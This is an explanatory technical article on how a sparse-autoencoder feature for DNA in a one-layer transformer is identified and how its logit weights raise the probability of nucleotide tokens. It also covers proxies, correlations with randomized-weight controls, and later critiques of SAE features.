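# How a single sparse-autoencoder feature raises the probability of matching tokens in a language model

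## Background: next-token prediction and sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model. That activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few components, called features, drawn from a large set. Many features are active on one recognisable kind of text, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA letters. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts.

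Some features are active on a particular kind of text and also raise the probability that the model gives to more text of that kind. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described an early example: a feature that is active on DNA sequences and raises the probability of tokens such as AGT and GCC. The steps a model takes from text to prediction help explain how a feature can have this effect and why it might have none.

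### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a few letters. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

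The standard architecture for next-token prediction is the transformer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, present it as parallel streams, one for each token position. Each stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table and combines with information about position. Each part of the model then computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream.

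Two kinds of part do the adding. Attention is the only one that brings in information from other positions, and in a model of this type only from earlier ones. The embedding of the token CAT is the same in a headline about pets and in a gene sequence, so anything later in the model that distinguishes the two cases depends on attention having carried something over from the preceding tokens. The other part is the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron; Jurafsky and Martin call it the feedforward layer), which works on one position at a time:

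$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{r}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{r}W_1 + \mathbf{b}_1)\,W_2 + \mathbf{b}_2$$

The first matrix maps the stream vector $\mathbf{r}$ to a longer vector. ReLU replaces the negative entries of this longer vector with zero, and the resulting entries are the activations of the layer's neurons. The second matrix maps these activations back to a vector of the stream's width. The SAE of 2023 took the neuron activations as its input.

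After the last layer comes a normalising step, layer norm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Because of the division, the same addition to the stream counts for less when the rest of the stream is large. A final matrix, the unembedding, then turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

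$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Raising a single logit by 2 multiplies that token's odds by $e^2$, about 7.4. This raises a token's probability from 1% to 6.9%, or from one in a million to about seven in a million. The same increase in a logit can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how probable the token was without it.

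### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some individual neurons in an MLP layer have a clear function, but many do not. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. This neuron's activation alone does not reveal which of the four kinds of text is present, and switching it off to measure its effect disturbs the model's handling of all four. One of the researchers scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale for how easy they were to interpret, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not even form a hypothesis about it.

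The leading explanation is superposition. Thousands of properties of text may be useful to a model that has only a few hundred neurons. The model can still represent them if each property has its own direction in activation space, meaning its own combination of neurons. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the properties interfere with one another. The interference stays small when few properties are present at once, and most are rare. Arabic script, for instance, makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the 2023 model's training data.

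Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as a small calculation in the same paper shows. In the example, there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on the first kind, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on the first two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Bricken and colleagues had also tried training models whose neurons rarely fire together, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They gave up on building an interpretable model and instead decomposed an ordinary one after training.

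### The sparse autoencoder

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the vector of neuron activations at one token. The SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature activations $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_e$ corresponds to one feature. The closer $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d$ lies to the row's direction, the larger their dot product. The bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ shifts the threshold, and ReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive activation $f_i$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ for feature $i$, so the rebuilt vector in the second equation is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of these directions, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}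 = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$.

Each feature has an encoder row, which determines when it is on, and a decoder column, which determines what it contributes. The two can point in different directions. Bricken and colleagues let the two sets of weights vary independently, and found that when several features had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart, which helps keep the features from firing on each other's text. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reported in a comment published with the paper that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder row and decoder column was only 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle).

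Training minimises the following loss over a set $X$ of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in X}\Big(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1\Big)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the problem would have no definite answer, because a vector in 512 dimensions can be written as a combination of 4,096 directions in infinitely many ways. The penalty favors combinations with little total activation, which in practice have few active features.

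If the decoder columns could grow freely, training could make the L1 penalty vanish without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the columns at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, which has the same effect. Some later SAEs drop the L1 term. In the TopK design, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses, the encoder keeps the K largest activations at each token and sets all others to zero.

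Stronger algorithms for this kind of decomposition exist. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE partly because it scales better to billions of data points, and partly because they worried that a sufficiently powerful method might recover information from the activations that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is one matrix followed by a ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as the MLP layer it describes.

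### The 2023 models and their features

The language model was a one-layer transformer with one attention block, one MLP block of 512 neurons, and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They chose a single layer partly because it makes the path from the MLP's neurons to the logits short and nearly linear. They called this model transformer A. They also trained a transformer B, which had the same design and data and differed only in the random seed that set its initial weights, to check whether a feature found in A also appears in a separately trained model.

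The training data for the SAEs came from running the transformers on 40 million passages and saving the vector of neuron activations at each of 250 tokens per passage. Training used just over 8 billion of these vectors. At four points during training, features that had stopped firing were reset towards inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

They trained SAEs of many sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, and numbered the runs. They examined A/1 most closely. It has 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Of these, 168 never fired on a test set of 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, which leaves 3,636. The DNA feature is labeled A/1/2937 because it is feature 2937 of run 1 on transformer A. B/1 is the matching run on transformer B, and A/neurons/67 is an ordinary neuron of transformer A. On the readability scale, the median neuron scored 0,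 while A/1's features had a median of 12 across separate bands of activation strength.

A feature's number has meaning only within the training run that produced it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, changing only the SAE's seed. When each SAE had 131,000 features, only 30% of them were shared across seeds. SAEs of the 2023 type, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Still, a list of features is better read as one workable way to divide up the activations than as an inventory of the model's contents.

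### What the training objective leaves out

The SAE is trained only on activation vectors. Its loss does not involve the next token or the matrices that turn those activations into logits. Activations reflect the statistics of the text as well as what the model does with it. DNA, for example, looks unlike anything else in the Pile, and that difference could leave a trace in the neurons whether or not the later weights respond to it. An SAE could well learn a feature for DNA in either case.

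Good reconstruction doesn't show that any single feature affects the model's output, or that the SAE has found the right features. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron activations with A/1's reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 21% of the amount it rises when the whole MLP layer is zeroed, so the features together preserve most of what the layer contributes. Bricken and colleagues think this comparison makes the SAE look better than it is, because a model with its MLP zeroed is a very poor baseline. The 21% also measures the combined effect of thousands of features, and would barely change if one of them did nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

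Some of these failures follow from the objective itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Merging them even lowers the L1 penalty. Two perpendicular features that are always on at strength 1 incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of about $1.4\lambda$.

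A feature's readability is not a reliable guide either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open models and on copies of them with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to try to pick out the tokens on which the feature fires. In many settings, especially in the larger models, these scores were about as high for the random copies, which cannot predict text, as for the trained models. However, features in the random copies tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

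Heap and colleagues count the 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues as a case where automated scores clearly differed between trained and randomized models, but the paper's appendix reports more mixed results. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of transformer A's weight matrices, the shuffled model's features got a higher median score than A/1's, because so many of them fired on a single token and were trivial to describe. A/1's features scored higher only when single-token features were excluded.

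The SAE's training loss does not involve the path from neurons to logits, so Bricken and colleagues argue that any sensible pattern in a feature's effects on the output must be a property of the model. Feature A/1/2937 fires on DNA, but that could be due to the text alone. To test whether the model uses the feature, one can change the feature's contribution while keeping the text fixed, and measure how the probabilities of tokens such as AGT and GCC change.

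## What switches the DNA feature on, and what correlation can show

An experiment of that kind relies on A/1/2937 being a DNA feature. To check this, Bricken and colleagues wanted a measure that covers the feature's whole range of activations over tens of millions of tokens, because many polysemantic neurons look consistent when judged only by their strongest examples. That is too many tokens to label by hand, so they wrote a formula, which they call a proxy, to estimate whether a token belongs to a DNA sequence. They then compared its output with the feature's activations.

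### A formula for spotting DNA

The proxy compares two models of where a string $s$ came from. In one, the string is DNA, and each character is a random draw from A, T, C and G with probability 1/4. In the other, it is ordinary text from the Pile, and each token is an independent draw with a probability equal to its overall frequency $p(t)$. For a string of $n$ nucleotide letters, the proxy is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

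$$\ln\frac{P(s \mid \text{DNA})}{P(s)}, \qquad P(s \mid \text{DNA}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n}, \qquad P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

A positive value means the string is more probable as DNA than as ordinary text. Features act on logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant, so Bricken and colleagues expected features to track log-likelihoods and therefore used the logarithm.

Suppose AGT and GCC each make up one in a million tokens. Then AGTGCC has a probability of $10^{-12}$ as ordinary text and $4^{-6}$, about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$, as DNA. The log ratio is about 19, strongly in favor of DNA.

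Single tokens are less reliable. If CAT makes up one in 100,000 tokens, its log ratio is about 7 even in an article about pets, because three random nucleotides spell CAT one time in 64. The researchers therefore scored only strings of at least two tokens. A feature may also respond to earlier text, so for each token they scored the strings that end there and kept the highest value. The scores fell into two clearly separate groups, and the researchers reduced each score to a yes or no according to its sign.

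The Pearson correlation between this yes-or-no proxy and the activations of A/1/2937 is 0.8, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Even a perfect DNA detector would probably score below 1, because the proxy takes only two values while the feature's activation varies in strength. For example, if a feature were active on exactly the tokens where the proxy is positive, with strengths spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation would be about 0.87.

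### Where the feature and the proxy disagree

Bricken and colleagues also drew random examples at four levels of activation, including zero, and looked at the ones where the feature and the proxy disagreed. In all but two of these, the feature was on and the text was DNA, but it included characters outside the proxy's alphabet. One example contained the triplets TGG AGT, separated by a space. Proxies of this type give a character outside the alphabet a probability of $10^{-10}$, so one space lowers the log ratio by 23. With the token frequencies assumed above, the log ratio falls from 19 to about −4, and the proxy classifies the DNA sequence as ordinary text.

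The feature was also on at the characters '- in the string 5'-TCT. This prefix contains no DNA sequence, but one normally follows it, because biologists write 5' (five prime) for one end of a DNA strand. Switching the feature off there makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow. In the one case where the proxy was positive but the feature was off, the text was DNA, and the feature came on at the next token. The feature can stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only feature of A/1 that is active.

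These examples suggest that the correlation of 0.8 understates how closely the feature follows DNA. But there are only a few of them, and the people judging them already had a DNA feature in mind. Above an activation of 6, all ten random examples were DNA, though the true share could still be as low as about 75%. The feature and the proxy disagree mostly at weaker activations.

### Specificity and sensitivity

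A correlation combines specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the share of the feature's active tokens at which the context is present, and sensitivity is the share of the context's tokens at which the feature is active. (Statisticians call the first quantity precision. In medicine, specificity means the share of healthy people who test negative.) Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity because it is low for polysemantic units. Low sensitivity may only mean that several features divide the context among them.

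"Towards Monosemanticity" gives the most detailed figures for A/1/3450, a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, a share about 620 times as large. Its share is 25% among tokens that barely activate the feature and 98% among those with activations above 5. Because larger activations have larger effects on the logits, the weak activations, which are less specific to Arabic, also affect the model's predictions least.

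The proxy for a script works differently from the one for DNA. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, keeps Arabic letters in blocks of their own, so a program can recognise them directly. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

If every character in $s$ comes from an Arabic block, the numerator on the right is 1 and the log ratio is $\ln(1/0.0013)$, about 6.6. A single character from outside those blocks, even a space or punctuation mark that Arabic shares with other scripts, lowers the numerator to $10^{-10}$.

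The correlation between this proxy and the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, is 0.74. It falls short of 1 partly because the feature does miss some Arabic text. In the random examples, it was off at five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was on in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second.

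When the context is rare and the feature is treated as simply on or off, there is a convenient approximation for the correlation:

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

Both quantities depend on how the proxy defines the context, so a definition that is too broad lowers the measured sensitivity of a good feature. This seems to be the main problem with base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits, + and /. The proxy treats a base64 string as a random sequence of these characters, but it is also positive on hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F and have their own feature, A/1/3817. The proxy's correlation with the base64 feature, A/1/2357, is only 0.38. By the approximation above, a feature would have this correlation if it were active on one in seven of the tokens where the proxy is positive and nowhere else.

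The Hebrew feature, A/1/416, has a correlation of 0.55 with its proxy. Here too, a second feature is part of the reason the correlation is not higher: A/1/1016 is active on the token that forms the first half of most Hebrew letters, and predicts the second half. A/1/416 is also often strongly active on spaces and punctuation, which the proxy counts as not Hebrew.

We can check whether the proxies are at fault by comparing features directly with each other, without a proxy. For each feature in A/1, Bricken and colleagues searched B/1, the SAE trained on transformer B, for the feature whose activations correlated best with it over about 41 million tokens.

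| Context | Feature in A/1 | Correlation with the proxy | Best match in B/1 | Correlation with the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |

The correlations with the proxies range from 0.38 to 0.80, while those with the matching features range from 0.85 to 0.92. If the base64 feature were active haphazardly, a separately trained model would be unlikely to have a feature active in nearly the same places. Both features probably follow a definite pattern that the proxy describes badly. However, all four features are favorable cases, which the researchers chose because their contexts are easy to define. They noted that a proxy for text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to write.

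### No matching neuron, but a matching feature

The DNA feature, A/1/2937, has no close counterpart among the neurons, so the SAE does not seem to have simply picked out a neuron that already responded to DNA. Bricken and colleagues found that the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's is A/neurons/67, but DNA is only a tiny fraction of the text that activates it. The neuron with the largest weight in the feature's direction, A/neurons/227, has no DNA among its top examples. The other three features have no close counterpart either. The Arabic and Hebrew features share the same best-correlated neuron, A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who examined transformer A one neuron at a time would probably not have discovered that the model distinguishes DNA from other text.

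The match with B/1/3680 shows that the DNA feature doesn't depend on one random seed. Their correlation is 0.92, while the median feature in A/1 has a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in B/1. The median neuron has a correlation of only 0.46 with its best match among transformer B's neurons. But the two transformers have the same design and were trained on the same data, so a pattern in the text could explain the match.

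### What remains when the weights are random

Bricken and colleagues tested how much of what an SAE finds comes from the text alone by shuffling the model's weights, which destroys what it learned, and training an SAE on the result. Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents), but the researchers couldn't work out what distinguished those parts from the rest. They concluded that training the model gives its activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

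By this standard, A/1/2937 looks more like a product of training. It fires on many different tokens and depends on the ones before them, whereas a single-token feature for CAT would fire on CAT everywhere. Still, the control doesn't rule out a cruder DNA feature in an untrained model. Attention with random weights still sums information from earlier tokens, and that sum will be different after a long run of nucleotide letters than in English prose.

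Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of features often score about as well for randomised Pythia models as for trained ones, and they discuss why this kind of structure might survive randomisation. Suppose the input to a layer is a mixture of a few active properties, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists how strongly each property is present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$ plus noise. This changes the directions, but the same few properties are still active, and an SAE can still be trained to find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial networks that random layers can make activations sparser than their inputs. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

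In another control, Heap and colleagues took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so that two instances of the same word had nothing in common. The automated score then fell close to chance. This suggests that giving a token the same embedding each time is often enough for a good score, even if the rest of the network has learned nothing. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller models they tested, which is somewhat reassuring about the 2023 results, since those come from a model smaller than any of these. Heap and colleagues also say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that an average score doesn't demonstrate this.

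Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the encoder rows at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. In another, they fixed the decoder's directions at random, and in a third they let those directions move only slightly from their random starting points. On activations from open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B, the partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting properties such as sentiment from individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour. Predicting a property from a feature is a similar test to comparing A/1/2937 with a DNA proxy. These SAEs had 73,728 features, and in a set that large some will correlate with almost any common property of text. A strong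 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the categories the model itself uses.

The shuffled one-layer model does differ sharply from the trained one in its outputs. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the description of a feature and 100 tokens. Half the tokens were random, and half were ones the feature promotes according to the model's weights. Claude had to judge which could plausibly come next. Its median accuracy was 74% for A/1's features, 53% for neurons and 50% for the shuffled model, which is chance. The shuffling had also scrambled the output weights, so chance accuracy is unsurprising there. The 74% is more informative because Claude had written the descriptions mostly from the text that activates each feature.

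### When a feature tracks a surface cue

A feature learned in training may reliably separate two kinds of text and still respond to something other than what its label suggests. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features of the kind other researchers had presented as signs of reasoning. They ran six open models on passages of step-by-step reasoning and on ordinary text from the Pile, each cut to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

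In their main experiments, the selected features had an average $d$ between about 0.7 and 1.0. With two groups of equal size, a $d$ of 1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. The starting evidence was weaker than for the DNA feature, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one is measured per passage and the other per token.

Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most activated a feature, typically three tokens, into passages that contained no reasoning. Depending on the configuration, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, the threshold for a small effect. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Even in the configuration where the fewest features responded, the inserted tokens raised the average activation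 from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text.

For the features that hadn't responded, they had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what the feature detects and write counterexamples, both texts without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Feature 163 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, for example, was highly active on passages in which a model plans an explanation, but also on travel advice saying that tourists who want to reach a ruined temple first need to cross the jungle. It seems to detect a grammatical pattern, "to do X" followed by words like "first" and "need to". A paraphrase of one of the planning passages that kept the meaning but dropped this pattern did not activate the feature. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

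Sparsity may explain this. In a simplified model from the same paper, the activations during reasoning consist of a fixed cue of strength $a$, such as the word "wait", and a variable part of overall strength $b$, spread over $m$ perpendicular directions. With an L1 penalty $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $m = 100$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The variable part has a typical strength of only 0.1 in each direction, below the threshold of 0.2, so it loses about 99% of its energy. In this example, the sparse code keeps the recurring word and discards nearly everything that varies between pieces of reasoning.

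The search for counterexamples ran for up to ten rounds to find three of each kind, a severe test that many useful detectors might fail. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone. They don't treat an effect on the output as proof of reasoning either, because amplifying a feature for "wait" can make the model write "wait" more often, which may change how it continues, without the feature representing anything about the reasoning itself. When they amplified three of their candidates in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions fell or, in one case, stayed the same.

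This criticism applies less to the DNA feature because its label is a weaker claim. The label means only that the feature responds to a surface pattern, random strings made from four letters, which is how the proxy models DNA. The proxy doesn't support the stronger claims that A/1/2937 represents genetics or that it distinguishes real genes from random nucleotides.

### What the correlations establish

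The activation evidence supports the claim that A/1/2937 responds selectively to written nucleotide sequences in text like the Pile, usually starting a few tokens into the sequence. It also shows that a weighted sum and a threshold can recover this information from transformer A's neuron activations, and that no single neuron represents it as clearly. The match in B/1 shows that the same thing happens in a second model trained on the same data. It is less certain how much of the pattern is due to training, since random networks preserve some structure of this kind.

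These correlations don't show whether the model uses the feature. Suppose someone edited the second matrix of transformer A's MLP layer so that the feature's direction no longer affected the residual stream. The neuron activations are computed before that matrix is applied, so they would stay the same, as would the feature's correlations of 0.8 with the proxy and 0.92 with B/1/3680. But A/1/2937 could no longer raise the probability of AGT or any other token.

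## Reading a feature's effect on the next token from the weights

After that edit, multiplying the feature's direction by the edited matrix gives a vector of zeros, so the feature adds nothing to the residual stream and cannot change any token's logit. With transformer A's real weights, the product is not zero. Passing it through the rest of the model gives, for each token in the vocabulary, the approximate change in that token's logit per unit of the feature's activation. Bricken and colleagues call these numbers logit weights. They can be computed from the SAE's decoder and the model's own matrices, without running the model on any text.

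### From the feature's direction to the logits

The SAE rewrites the vector of neuron activations as a sum, with a leftover error $\mathbf{e}$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

The MLP layer multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by its second matrix, $W_2$, which maps the 512 neurons to the residual stream's 128 dimensions. This step is linear, so feature $i$'s term in the sum adds $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i W_2$ to the stream, regardless of which other features are active. Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is written as a row, and $\mathbf{d}_i W_2$ is the feature's direction in the stream.

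Next comes layer norm, the one remaining step that isn't linear. For a stream vector $\mathbf{r}$ with mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma(\mathbf{r})$, it computes

$$\text{LN}(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{r} - \bar{r}}{\sigma(\mathbf{r})} \odot \boldsymbol{\gamma} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A fixed matrix $\pi$ can subtract the mean, and multiplying by the learned scale $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is linear too. The division causes the trouble, because $\sigma(\mathbf{r})$ depends on the whole stream, including the feature's own contribution. Bricken and colleagues approximate the scaling with a diagonal matrix $L$, which amounts to using one typical value of $\sigma$ in every context. The learned offset $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the same whatever the feature does, so it drops out. Finally, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the 128 numbers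 into one score per token. The whole chain is

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{d}_i\, W_2\, \pi\, L\, W_U$$

The entry $v_{ik}$ is the logit weight of feature $i$ on token $k$, and the token's logit is approximately

$$u_k \approx c_k + \sum_i f_i\, v_{ik}$$

Here $c_k$ covers everything that reaches the logits without passing through a feature: the current token's embedding, the output of attention, the biases and the SAE's error.

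*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Anthropic paper, introduced the practice of splitting the logits into contributions from separate routes through the model. It also points out that the fixed parts of layer norm can be merged into the neighboring matrices, leaving only a scaling factor that varies with the context.

Transformer A has only one layer, so a feature has no other route to the output. A feature active at one position directly affects only the prediction for the next token.

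A neuron's logit weights are computed the same way, with the neuron's row of $W_2$ in place of $\mathbf{d}_i W_2$. A feature's logit weights are therefore a weighted sum of the neurons' logit weights, with the entries of $\mathbf{d}_i$ as coefficients. For the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. This sum can promote Arabic tokens with little effect on other tokens, even if no single neuron does so, because the neurons' effects on the other tokens can cancel.

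### What a logit weight does to a probability

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so raising all of a feature's logit weights by 5 would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Bricken and colleagues set it by shifting each feature's weights so that their median is zero. If a feature strongly affects only a small part of the vocabulary, the median is its effect on an ordinary token. A weight of 0.5 then means that each unit of activation raises the token's logit by 0.5 relative to an ordinary token's.

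Suppose a DNA feature has a logit weight of 0.5 on every DNA token and 0 on every other token. At an activation of 6, it adds 3 to the logit of each DNA token, which multiplies the odds of a DNA token by $e^3$, about 20. If the DNA tokens had a combined probability of 0.10 without the feature, it raises their odds from about 0.11 to 2.2 and their combined probability to about 0.69. AGT and GCC both become about 6.9 times as probable, so the feature makes DNA more probable without favoring one triplet over another.

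The same invented feature has very different effects at other activations and from other starting points:

| Activation | Added to each DNA logit | Odds multiplied by | Probability of DNA, starting from 0.10 | Starting from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.0045 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.020 |
| 12 | 6 | 403 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

The logits change in proportion to the activation, but the odds change exponentially, so doubling the activation squares the factor that multiplies the odds. A strong activation also raises the loss more when the next token doesn't match. In the example with an activation of 6 and a starting probability of 0.10, the model's loss falls by about 1.9 if a DNA token comes next and rises by about 1.1 if any other token does. The feature therefore lowers the average loss only if a DNA token follows more than about 36%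 of the time, so training should favor strong activations only where the context makes DNA likely.

A positive logit weight doesn't guarantee that a token becomes more probable. The new probability of token $k$ is

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\, e^{f_i v_{ik}}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{f_i v_{ij}}}$$

and the denominator grows along with the promoted tokens. In the example it is about 2.9. A rare token outside the DNA group with a weight of 0.1 would gain 0.6 in its logit, a factor of 1.8, and its probability would still fall by more than a third. Tokens compete for a fixed total, and only those with a larger push than the probability-weighted competition gain anything.

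### The tokens that the DNA feature promotes

For A/1/2937, the tokens with the largest logit weights all consist of nucleotide letters, such as AGT and GCC. In a histogram of the feature's logit weights, most of the vocabulary forms one large peak, and the DNA tokens form a small separate peak to its right. The matching feature in transformer B, B/1/3680, has the same kind of top tokens, and they also stand apart from most of the vocabulary. The SAE's training did not involve $W_2$ or $W_U$, so this pattern comes from the model itself.

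The other three features that Bricken and colleagues examined closely also have a second mode. For the Arabic feature, it consists of Arabic characters and tokens that help to spell them. UTF-8, the usual byte encoding for Unicode, writes most Arabic letters as two bytes, and the first is often D8 or D9 in hexadecimal. Both of these bytes are tokens in the model's vocabulary, and both are in the second mode. This fits with the feature's tendency to fire on the second half of a split letter, since the first half of another letter is likely to follow. The feature promotes tokens in the same script as those it fires on, but the tokens themselves can differ. The second mode of the Hebrew feature, A/1/416, also contains Hebrew characters and the byte D7, with which most Hebrew letters begin.

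The base64 feature, A/1/2357, also has a second mode of tokens that hardly occur outside base64, but the transition between the two modes is more gradual than for the Arabic feature. Bricken and colleagues explain this with the token "fr", which is a plausible piece of base64 and also a common abbreviation for French. A token that is already fairly probable for other reasons needs less of a boost. For example, with the token frequencies assumed earlier for the DNA log ratio, the ideal boost in a DNA sequence would be about 9.7 for AGT and 7.4 for CAT, which is ten times as common in ordinary text. Almost any short string of English letters can turn up in base64, so tokens don't divide into base64 and non-base64 as cleanly as they divide into Arabic and non-Arabic script.

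The neurons most similar to these features have quite different logit weights. Many of the largest logit weights of A/neurons/489, the closest neuron to the Arabic feature, are on Russian and Korean tokens. Its weights on Arabic tokens lean only very slightly positive, and some are negative. A/neurons/470, the closest neuron to the base64 feature, promotes base64 tokens somewhat but affects other tokens, such as filename endings, much more.

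### Interference in the rest of the vocabulary

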